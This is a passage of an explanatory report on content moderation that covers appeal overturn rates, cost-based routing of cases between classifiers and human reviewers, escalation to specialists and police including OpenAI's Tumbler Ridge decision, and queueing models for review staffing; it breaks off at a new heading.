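People are more likely to contest bad decisions, as with YouTube's appeals in 2020, so the Centre's 70% doesn't mean that platforms get 70% of all hate speech reports wrong.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5%. Users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals (1,500) and 1% of the correct ones (950). If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 1,500 of 2,450, and the overturn rate is 61%.

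Suppose the platform makes its appeal button easier to find, and 3% of the people whose posts did break the rules start using it. Appeals rise to 4,350 and the overturn rate falls to 34%, although the software makes as many mistakes as before. A platform could also reach an overturn rate of zero by rejecting every appeal. So a low rate can result from good decisions, frivolous appeals or bad reviewers, and only an audit of a random sample can show which.

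Outside bodies see an even less typical set of cases, because many of their users have already lost an internal complaint and were dissatisfied enough to try again. The Centre may also read a platform's hate speech rule more strictly than the platform does, so an overturned decision may reflect a disagreement about the rule rather than a careless mistake. The gap between TikTok and YouTube could reflect worse moderation at TikTok or differences in who complains and about what.

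Cross-check's rates have a similar weakness. Later reviewers can apply exceptions that the first ones can't, such as newsworthiness, so they may clear a post that the first reviewer judged correctly under the ordinary rules. The Oversight Board found no evidence that Meta tracked whether decisions made through cross-check were more accurate than those made through its normal review.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for

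In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) accepted that platforms would rely more on software during the pandemic, but wanted them to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review as soon as the crisis eased. It also wanted platforms to give users a detailed notice and a simple way to challenge a removal, and to publish how many posts and accounts they acted on, why, and at whose request. EFF praised Twitter for issuing only temporary suspensions during that period. This was a sensible way to use an unreliable system, because a temporary suspension ends even if nobody reads the appeal.

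By July 2026, EFF no longer treated automated moderation as temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) wrote that automation had become permanent and that the remaining question was under what conditions companies should use it. They also acknowledged that software can spare poorly paid moderators from looking at horrific material.

In the second part of the series, EFF made eight recommendations. Software should help human moderators, not replace them. Companies should disclose when they use automation, regularly audit it for bias, assess its effects on human rights, and hold outside vendors to the same standards. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. The last two are for governments, which should not require automated moderation or dictate how platforms design their services.

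EFF's recommendation on appeals is stricter than the EU's Article 20. Under Article 20, software could draft rejections in bulk with a qualified employee supervising, while EFF wants a person to decide each appeal. The bans described earlier, in which automated systems rejected appeals from people with plausible explanations, are a good argument for EFF's version.

EFF's statistical evidence is less clear. EFF cites leaked Meta documents to show that software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the posts it deleted were nonviolent, since the software can hardly have deleted 77% of all nonviolent posts in Arabic. That would still be a terrible result, but we could infer little from it about how often an ordinary Arabic speaker lost a post.

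The main objection to EFF's proposal is that open appeals take a lot of human work and are easy to abuse. When the Board studied cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. If 1% of those led to an appeal, people would have to decide a million appeals a day. Spammers can also file appeals automatically, and reading those appeals delays people with real grievances. Meta made a similar argument against letting users apply for cross-check protection, saying the applications would contain too much noise and attract people trying to game the system.

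Reviewing appeals takes real work, but abuse by some users doesn't justify closing appeals to everyone. Wikipedia removes talk page access from a person who misuses it but leaves the ticket system open. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act lets a platform, after a warning, temporarily stop processing complaints from someone who often files obviously baseless ones. A platform can also group appeals about the same image and settle them with one decision, as Meta could have done with the 215 appeals over the Colombian cartoon.

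Meta also told the Board that it can't allow appeals for some kinds of content, such as violations of its child sexual exploitation policy. There are good reasons to limit how many staff see such images. But in a case like Athenia Rodney's, a reviewer could check the login records for signs of hacking without opening the images.

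## How cases are passed to the people who should decide them

People can't examine every case on a large platform. To keep review open, an operator has to work out which cases software can settle, which need a person, and who that person should be.

### The routing rule

Suppose a classifier estimates that a post has probability p of breaking a rule. The platform can remove the post, leave it up, or pay someone to look at it. Each choice has an expected cost:

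- Removing the post costs (1 − p) × R, where R is the harm from a wrong removal.
- Leaving it up costs p × M, where M is the harm from a missed violation.
- Reviewing it costs C, assuming for now that the reviewer is always right.

The platform should send a post to a person when removing it and leaving it up would each have an expected cost above C, the cost of a review. If p is the probability that the post breaks the rules, M is the cost of a miss and R is the cost of a wrong removal, then leaving the post up costs more than C when p is above C/M, and removing it costs more than C when p is below 1 − C/R. With C = 1, M = 10 and R = 4, those limits are 0.10 and 0.75. Software leaves up posts with p below 0.10 and removes those with p above 0.75, and people decide the rest.

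At p = 0.5, for example, removal costs 2 and leaving the post up costs 5, so a review saves 1. A review saves the most at about p = 0.29, where removing the post and leaving it up both cost about 2.86. If a review costs more than about 2.86, the platform should never request one.

The limits depend on what the software is about to do. A wrongful account ban might count as a loss of 40 instead of 4, which raises the upper limit from 0.75 to 0.975. A platform that uses the same threshold for deleting a post and for banning its author has probably set it wrongly for one of the two.

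Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong one time in ten, the expected loss from a review is 1 plus a tenth of the harm from a wrong decision, and the range where review is worthwhile shrinks to 0.15–0.57.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if p is a real probability. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the posts it scores at 0.9, about 90% do break the rule. If only 600 of 1,000 such posts break it, the software still removes all 1,000, because 0.9 is above 0.75. The 400 wrongful removals, at 4 points each, carry a total penalty of 1,600 points, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every post. Scores can also be too low. If 200 of 1,000 posts scored at 0.05 are violations, leaving them all up carries a penalty of 2,000 points.

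An overconfident classifier is hard to catch because its scores are too close to 0 or 1, so fewer cases reach the people who might notice the problem. Calibration can also get worse over time. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, describes "distribution shift", in which a tool performs worse on content that differs from its training data. This might happen when a war brings new slang.

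An operator can correct the scores with an audit. If reviewers judge 200 random posts scored at about 0.9 and find 120 violations, the platform should treat that score as 0.6. It has to audit each language separately. Suppose three quarters of the posts scored at 0.8 are in English, where 90% are violations, and the rest are in Kurdish, where 50% are. Overall, 80% are violations, so the classifier looks calibrated. Automatic removal is right for the English posts, but for the Kurdish ones it costs twice as much as a review.

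In October 2024, two weeks before elections in Iraqi Kurdistan, some viewers reported an audio clip to Meta as manipulated. Based on an internal "classifier score", Meta decided not to label the clip as AI-generated, according to The National (2025). The post drew more than 200,000 views.

Reports like these are evidence too, and the platform should combine them with the score. Suppose a score implies a 5% chance of a violation, or odds of 1 to 19, and users are three times as likely to report a violation as a harmless post. A report raises the odds to 3 to 19, a chance of about 14%. With the costs above, that's high enough to send the post to a person for review.

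### Learning to defer

The routing rule takes a finished classifier and decides what to do with its scores. Machine learning researchers have developed an alternative called *learning to defer*, in which they train the classifier and the decision to hand over together. For each training example they need the correct answer and the answer a human reviewer gave. The training then tries to minimise the total of

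(1 − d) × (cost of the model's error) + d × (cost of the reviewer's error + C)

where d is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it decides alone. Because d jumps between two values, standard training methods can't adjust it gradually, so researchers use a smooth approximation.

A system that learns to defer learns where people do better than it does, instead of only where it is unsure. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time on both 1,000 replies full of local slang and 1,000 blurry photographs, while reviewers are right on 95% of the replies but only 65% of the photographs. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send all 2,000 cases to people, who would make 400 mistakes. A system that has learned to defer would send them only the replies and decide the photographs itself, making 350 mistakes in total with half as many reviews.

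The model can also specialise in the cases it keeps, but that makes the platform more dependent on its reviewers. If they were all sent home, as in March 2020, the model would have to handle the cases it had learned least about. The system also learns the habits of the reviewers who produced its training data, so it may hand over the wrong cases after the staff or the rules change. It needs many cases that have both a reviewer's decision and a reliable correct answer, and these are expensive to collect. A platform without such records would do better to start with calibrated scores and the simple rule.

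### Sharing out scarce reviewers

The rule may send people more cases than they can handle. Suppose 1,000 posts have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rule sends 650 of them to reviewers, who have time for 300. The platform can reduce the number by counting each review as a loss of 2 points instead of 1. The rule then sends only posts with probabilities between 0.20 and 0.50, which are the 300 where a review saves the most. Reviewing them saves about 429 points, compared with about 279 for a random 300 of the 650.

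Reviewers differ in language and skill, so the platform needs a separate limit for each language or skill. Meta once wrongly removed a news report by a popular Urdu-language newspaper in India, and its programme for rechecking doubtful removals didn't get to the post. Meta told the Oversight Board that this was due to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers and to its software ranking the post below others in the queue. It restored the report only after the Board took up the appeal. The Board recommended that Meta increase review capacity in all languages and check whether the programme could rank likely mistakes better.

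### From the first reviewer to the police

The person who receives a case may not be the right one to decide it. The table shows how an invented social network could pass cases on. The deadlines are suggestions, except for the 90 days that EU law normally gives an outside dispute body.

| Handover | What starts it | What travels with the case | Who owns it | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software to first reviewer | A probability in the review range, or a credible user report | The post, the conversation around it, the score, the rule and any earlier decisions | The reviewer who opens it | 24 hours |
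| First reviewer to specialist | Reviewers disagree, someone threatens a named person, or the meaning depends on local politics | The same record, with the reviewer's reasons and the question they couldn't answer | A named specialist | 1 hour for a threat, 2 days otherwise |
| Specialist to policy team | The rules conflict or don't cover the case | The specialist's analysis and similar past cases | A named policy manager | 5 days |
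| Specialist to police | Evidence of danger to someone's life | The threat, what is known about its author and target, and nothing unrelated | A safety manager, who also decides what happens to the account | 1 hour |
| Company to outside body | A user's appeal, or a referral by the company | The full record, with the reasons given at each level | The outside body, with one employee to answer its questions | 90 days |

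Specialists go directly to the police because a threat to someone's life shouldn't wait for a policy debate. When a case is passed within the company, the sender should keep it until a named person accepts it. Otherwise it can sit unread, as Meta's alert about the Colombian police cartoon did.

Writing down reasons slows reviewers down, so it is easy to leave out. In one case about news reporting, Meta told the Oversight Board that it couldn't explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, because moderators don't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the content. A specialist who receives a case without written reasons has to start again, and nobody can tell whether the first reviewer misread the post or the rule.

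### A speech in Pakistan's parliament

On 16 May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing parliament. He described an ancient Egyptian "tradition" of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods, and said that Pakistan would not heal until public officials, including himself, were hanged. People shared the post about 20,000 times.

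Meta's software flagged a news outlet's post about a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times between June and September, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Ordinary reviewers examined two of those reports. One found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet was covered by Meta's cross-check program, so the post stayed up and went to the company's policy and subject experts. They decided that the rules allowed the post because it informed people about a speech, and that the threat in the speech was rhetorical anyway. Meta then referred the case to the Board, which agreed with the experts' decision in April 2024.

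The 45 flags were weak evidence because the same automated systems kept judging the same video, but the flags could still have got the post removed. If each new flag had gone to a new reviewer with a 10% chance of wrongly finding a violation, the chance of at least one wrong finding would have been 19% after two reviews and 99% after 45. A platform can prevent this by attaching the first decision to the post and sending a later flag to a specialist if it raises something new.

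Cross-check gave this post extra review because of who had posted it. An outlet outside the programme would probably have lost the video after the second reviewer's decision, despite the same disagreement. The route in the table therefore treats disagreement itself as grounds for escalation. Meta told the Board that reviewers handling large volumes find it hard to tell real threats from heated rhetoric, and that its experts consider more context. The Board accepted the difficulty but urged Meta to give ordinary reviewers precise guidance on figurative speech, which would leave fewer cases for the experts. As Vargas Penagos notes, the UN's expert on free expression has called for platforms to involve cultural and linguistic experts in each market.

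### The threatened journalist

In the Pakistani case, software and reviewers drew attention to the post. In another case at Meta, a woman in danger had to work out for herself how to reach the people who could act.

An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third post used a sexual slur against her and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. The journalist told the Oversight Board that the account's owner had a history of violence and had stalked her offline, and that his posts had led to many threats from others. Meta later referred posts dating from December 2024 to July 2025 to the Board, according to its *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

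Meta didn't review either bullseye image promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaints to internal teams. After the first escalation, Meta removed the post with the slur and gave the account a strike, but the threats stayed up. Meta identified the threats only after the second escalation, and then permanently disabled the account and others linked to the same user. Meta didn't contact the police because, it said, the journalist had already reported the threats herself.

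In its June 2026 decision *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board upheld the ban. It found that the images were credible threats to shoot a woman and encouraged others to do the same. But it was "seriously concerned" about the delay, and concluded that a user without her connections would have had no recourse. It also observed that Meta's staff presumably had as much chance to ask about the danger when she contacted them as the Board did later.

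The Board suggested that a lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta missed the threats at several points. Meta can ban an account for a single "egregious" violation, but its reviewers decide these cases using broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board wanted a more detailed framework, but one that left room for judgement because rigid instructions can also make reviewers miss a threat.

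The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account's owner, since faster action might have given him more chances to change. That argument is weaker than the one about the journalist, because Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and he carried on. But those restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it had no penalty between a ban on live video and a permanent ban. The Board thought that stopping a user from posting for a set period would be more likely to change their behaviour.

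The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal, that software seemed to have rejected their appeals, or that paying for Meta's support service hadn't helped. Like overturn rates, these comments don't measure how often Meta bans people wrongly, but they suggest that banned users, as well as victims, commonly have no way to reach a person. The Board can't normally take appeals from people who have lost their accounts. It received this case only because Meta referred it, as a trial of wider powers.

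The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* lists five principles for Meta and other platforms:

- Publish clear and complete rules on permanent bans.
- Give banned users detailed reasons and a way to appeal, and tell them whether a government asked for the ban and whether software took part in the review.
- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
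- Let users explain their appeals in writing, and give borderline cases priority for human review.
- Report in detail on how many accounts are disabled and why.

These principles would help a banned user more than they would have helped the journalist. She needed a reporting channel that sends threats against a named person straight to a specialist, with a deadline for review. The Board's criticism of the delay suggests a need for such a channel, but none of the five principles requires one.

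### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

OpenAI had a process for passing cases from software to specialists. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed it, and management decided against telling the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI banned the account that month.

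Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of the company, adds that some of those employees wanted to contact Canadian police. It quotes OpenAI's standard for a referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users didn't catch. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police.

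O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That may have been literally correct, because the attack was almost eight months away. But someone can be dangerous long before violence is imminent, and a test of imminence can miss them.

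The letter also said that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. They no longer depended on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot, because a user could pose a risk without doing so. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its software's thresholds.

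According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work started before the attack. If the new standard was already in use before the attack, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had recently banned for violence. A company that lowers its threshold for escalation should re-examine the cases that fell just short of the old one.

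In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the same month, describes the current process. Trained reviewers assess flagged conversations in context, a small number of serious cases receive an in-depth investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Because the risk must still be "imminent", whether a case reaches the police depends heavily on how flexibly staff interpret that word.

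Outsiders are still trying to find out what OpenAI's staff knew. More than thirty lawsuits accuse the company of failing to act, and British Columbia's government is also suing. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports, citing court documents, that OpenAI's software had flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that executives reviewed the flag and that nobody referred any of the later conversations to the police. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case.

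OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December a federal judge ordered their release, except for advice on weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge found OpenAI's reference to British Columbia's privacy law too vague and noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

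### The privacy case against wider reporting

OpenAI had reasons for setting a high bar for referring users to the police. According to Edelson, it told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. When staff pushed for more referrals, its legal team argued for users' privacy, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal. Some people use ChatGPT to write crime novels, and others tell it about violent thoughts because they want help and may tell no one if they expect to be reported.

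Caution in reporting users to the police is also justified because attackers are rare, so even a low error rate can make most reports wrong. Suppose that software flags 100,000 accounts for violent content in a year and ten of the users are planning an attack. Reviewers recognise eight of the ten and wrongly suspect 1% of the others. The police then receive about 1,008 reports, more than 99% of which concern people who were not planning an attack.

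But the police may know things that the company doesn't. NPR reports that officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. In the invented example, suppose the police have similar records on four of the eight dangerous people and 20 of the 1,000 harmless ones. One in six of those 24 people is dangerous, compared with one in 126 of the whole group, so the police would have a far better basis for a visit. The plaintiffs argue that a referral might have led the police to intervene in Tumbler Ridge. That's plausible, but nobody can know what officers would have done with a report about conversations eight months before the attack.

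OpenAI now refers far more cases to law enforcement. It used to refer 15 to 30 in a typical year, according to Inshorts' summary. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 from July to September 2026. At that pace, the yearly total would be at least about 27 times what it was. The count alone can't show whether the new standard is better, because it leaves out how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found useful. OpenAI plans to start publishing reports in early 2027.

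Companies already report some other harms in much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the main American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Child abuse images can usually be recognised from the file alone, while a violent conversation could be fiction, anger or a plan. Reporting violent conversations to the police in the same numbers would therefore expose many more innocent people.

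A company may also be quicker to report threats to police when its own staff are the targets. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its employees and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports concerned threats made in conversations with Claude, and the company handed over identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. Threats against a known target are easier to act on than violent scenarios with no named victim, which may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's decision in 2025. But the Instagram journalist was also a known target, and she got a response only through friends at Meta.

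Some follow-up requires no disclosure. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account, it could have kept the case open, assigned it to a specialist and set dates to search for new accounts on the same device. Court documents cited by NPR show that she created her second account on that device. If a specialist had found it, the company would have had new evidence to weigh against its referral standard while there was still time to act.

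## Review capacity and the backlog after a stop

Reviewers usually get busier when an operator stops a pipeline. They have to decide what to do with items on hold and handle complaints from people who hear about the fault, and they may need to recheck items the pipeline has already released. While these cases wait, readers keep finding false articles and wrongly banned users stay locked out. So the operator has to estimate how long the work will take and decide which cases come first.

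### Clearing 10,000 doubtful items

Suppose an audit casts doubt on five days of the example publisher's output, or 10,000 items. If the pipeline stays off, the ten reviewers can spend all 900 of their daily checks on those items and finish in about 11 days. If the publisher restarts the pipeline at once and normal work takes 500 checks a day, only 400 remain for the backlog, and clearing it takes 25 days. In general, the number of days is

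backlog ÷ (checks available per day − new work per day)

| New work per day | Days to clear 10,000 items | Days to clear 1,500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pipeline off) | 11 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 700 | 50 | 7.5 |
| 800 | 100 | 15 |
| 900 | never | never |

The last column applies if version labels show that the fault is limited to one template, which accounts for 15% of the items. The reviewers then finish in under two days with the pipeline off.

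The amount of new work strongly affects how long a backlog takes to clear, because reviewers can spend only their remaining capacity on the backlog. Suppose reviewers can check 900 items a day and 500 new items arrive each day. If publicity about the fault brings in 300 more complaints a day, new work rises to 800 items a day, and the time to clear a backlog of 10,000 items rises from 25 days to 100.

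If the pipeline stays off for 11 days, the publisher will fail to release about 22,000 items, some of them urgent. It can often avoid this by using the first few hours to locate the fault. With ten templates, reviewers can check 40 random items from each, 400 in all, in less than half a day. If the fault spoils a fifth of one template's items, they will almost certainly see it, and the publisher can restart the other nine. They would miss a fault that spoils only 4% about one time in five, so the publisher would need larger samples to rule it out.

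### Why waits grow near full use

Cases also have to wait in ordinary times, whenever several arrive together. *Little's law* connects the length of a queue to the wait:

average number of items waiting = average arrivals per day × average wait in days

If 500 cases arrive each day and wait two days on average, the queue holds about 1,000. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) presents average queue length and average wait as important measurements for a manager. The law relates the two through the arrival rate, so an operator that has never timed its reviews can calculate the average wait by dividing the number of queued cases by daily arrivals. The law describes long-run averages in a stable queue, so it can mislead while a backlog is growing or shrinking.

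A second formula gives the wait from the workload. Suppose one reviewer can decide μ cases an hour, λ cases an hour arrive at random, and the time each case takes varies widely around its average. In the long run, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

At four minutes a check, μ is 15.

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Cases arriving per hour | Average time to a decision |
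|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 12 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 13.5 | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 14.25 | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 14.85 | 6 hours 40 minutes |

Raising the reviewer's utilization from 50% to 90% adds 32 minutes to the average wait, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another six hours. The reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for a busy one. At 99% utilization, the reviewer has only 36 spare seconds an hour, so a burst of ten extra cases, which is 40 minutes of work, takes about 67 hours to clear.

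When ten reviewers share one queue and are busy nearly all the time, a case waits about a tenth as long as it would with one equally busy reviewer, because any free reviewer can take it. A platform loses this advantage when it divides its reviewers by language. If only one of them reads Kurdish, Kurdish cases wait as long as the table shows, even when the English reviewers are free.

In *QUEST*, Facebook researchers Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) found the same steep rise when they simulated the company's review queues. They tested a plan to move one queue of cases to reviewers in Texas. The move raised the work from 1,601 to 1,653 of the 1,660 reviewer hours available, or from 96.4% to 99.6% of capacity. This 3% increase in work raised the average time to a decision about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The simple formula predicts roughly an eightfold rise, because the spare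 time fell from 59 hours to 7. Facebook disguised some of the figures in the paper, so the example is better evidence of the pattern than of the company's real waiting times.

In a normal week, the example publisher's reviewers use 500 of their 900 checks. The 400 spare checks keep ordinary waits short and let the publisher recover from a stop, though they may make it look overstaffed. A company that lays off reviewers, as Meta did in 2026, loses some of that protection unless it also reduces the work.

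### How Facebook measured and ordered the work

The simple formula wasn't enough for Facebook, because arrivals and staffing change during the day and reviewers have different skills. The QUEST simulator replays past cases using each reviewer's schedule and skills, the time each case took, and the views each post gained while it waited. Managers can add work to a simulated queue and see the effect before they hire or retrain anyone. The paper's example is a sudden addition of 200 hours of moderation, compared with about 667 hours for the publisher's 10,000 doubtful items.

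Hours of review time are a better measure of the backlog than the number of cases. At Facebook, some cases took a few seconds to review and others took many minutes. One report about a page could produce a separate case for each post on it, and two users who reported the same post at different times could create two cases.

Facebook used to review reports mostly in the order they arrived. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a newer system that ranks cases by how severe the harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta lists the same three factors today.

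In QUEST, when a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a broad group of queues, then a queue in that group that matches the reviewer's skills, then the top case in that queue. One way to rank the cases is by "review value", the bad experiences that a review is likely to prevent for the effort it takes, which depends on predicted views, severity and review time. Suppose two posts are equally severe. The first will get another 6,000 views and takes three minutes to review, while the second will get another 10,000 and takes ten. The first ranks higher, at 2,000 views per minute of review against 1,000. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), the reviewer then decides the case, moves it to another queue or puts it back.

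Ranking queues strictly can leave the lowest one with no reviewers. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a system that reserved 40% of selections for a lower-value group of queues. Strict ranking produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, but less when they were plentiful. A platform that reserves time for less harmful cases therefore gives up some protection during a shortage, but those cases still get reviewed.

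### Who waits longest

Changing the order of a queue mostly moves the waiting from some people to others. Suppose one reviewer is busy 95% of the time and a fifth of the cases are urgent. In first-come order, cases wait an average of 76 minutes before the reviewer opens them. If the reviewer takes urgent cases first, those wait about 5 minutes and the rest about 94, which is a good trade. But if staff mark four fifths of the cases as urgent, the urgent ones wait 16 minutes and the others more than five hours. The average over all cases is 76 minutes in all three situations, assuming that urgent cases take no longer to decide.

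When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them, handling them in order of arrival makes everyone's wait grow without limit. Ranking the cases still allows quick decisions on those at the top, but those at the bottom may never get a decision.

Reviewing items in the order they arrived is hardest on people harmed by fast-spreading or dangerous posts, because a death threat waits behind every insult that arrived before it. It also means the publisher reviews its oldest articles first, while the newest, which probably have the most readers still to come, wait up to 11 days. The publisher should start with items that falsely accuse or endanger someone, then review the most widely read. If 2,000 of the 10,000 items will get most of the remaining readers, the reviewers can finish those in a little over two days.

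Ranking the backlog by harm and reach leaves posts with small audiences waiting longest. This works especially badly for appeals, because a removed post gains no new views even if the removal was wrong. The Colombian police cartoon had three views when Meta removed it, so a ranking by reach would have put its appeal near the bottom, even though the same media-matching bank entry was deleting copies across the platform. Platforms should instead rank appeals by what the user has lost and by how many other decisions depend on the same rule.

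One way to stop low-ranked cases from waiting forever is to raise their priority as they age. Makhijani and colleagues tested this formula:

priority = chance of escalation + α × (a term that grows with time in the queue)

The operator chooses α, which sets how much waiting raises a case's priority. If waiting adds 0.1 a day, a case that starts at 0.1 reaches the same priority as a new case at 0.9 after eight days. In the simulation, fewer cases missed their deadline when α was higher, but the cases that needed escalation waited longer.

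Reach is also hard to predict. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rankings in use. LinkedIn has ranked cases by the probability of a violation, and Meta has multiplied that probability by recent views. The third ranking multiplies it by the number of future views a post is likely to get.

Their example shows how both view-based rankings can fail. In each period one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can check one item. An unchecked text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unchecked video does 3 units in its first period, and then is equally likely to stop spreading or to do 6 units in each of the next four. Both rankings always put the new video first, so the reviewer never checks a text post, and the harm averages 10 units a period. It would average 8 if the reviewer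 instead waited a period to see whether each video takes off, checked the ones that do, and otherwise checked the new text post.

Gocmen and colleagues propose a ranking for review queues that caps predicted views, so that a small chance of a huge audience doesn't dominate. They tested it on the viewing histories of 14,041 YouTube videos, with invented probabilities of a violation. It needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than the two view-based rankings to prevent the same number of harmful views. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which helped fund the research. The method assumes steady arrivals and staffing, so the savings may not apply to the rush after a stop.

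### Staffing for hate speech

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated how many reviewers it would take to protect people from hate speech on Twitter, now X. They sampled 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. The sample covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with extra samples from four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's rules at the time.

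Researchers found that an average of 0.29% of tweets across the languages they studied were hateful, or about 225,000 a day. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

Software couldn't reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but it was good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers therefore simulated a pipeline in which a model ranks the tweets and people read from the top. The ranking multiplies the model's hate score by the logarithm of early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The number of tweets that people can decide in a day is

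moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

The simulation assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that each tweet needs three reviewers, so 100 moderators can decide on roughly 26,700 tweets a day. The researchers took the number of moderators for each language from X's report for late 2023 and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech.

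At that level of staffing, the simulated pipeline prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. It made a meaningful difference in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The researchers then worked out what better results would cost for all eight languages:

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
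|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

Preventing engagement requires less review because a few tweets attract most of it. About 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the early engagement, and two thirds drew none. But a hateful reply that nobody likes or shares can still reach the person it attacks, and the engagement measure doesn't count that harm.

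Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not technical limits. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate speech in English alone would cost about 1.3% of revenue, while the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10%. Doing so in all eight languages would cost more than the EU's maximum fine of 6% and less than the British maximum, though the difference from the British maximum is not statistically reliable. Comparing the cost with fines makes the spending look more attractive than it is, because a platform would pay its moderators every year and might never receive the maximum fine.

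The cost estimates could be too high or too low. They assume three reviewers per tweet, which is probably more than platforms use, but they cover only wages and assume that reviewers catch every hateful tweet they read. The simulation also assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears while working at full capacity all day. Reviewers who are always busy build up queues, so prompt decisions would take more staff. The differences between languages are more reliable because they are so large. Roughly 1,000 moderators provided a high level of protection in German, while a similar result in Arabic took at least ten times as many.

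### When work grows faster than staff

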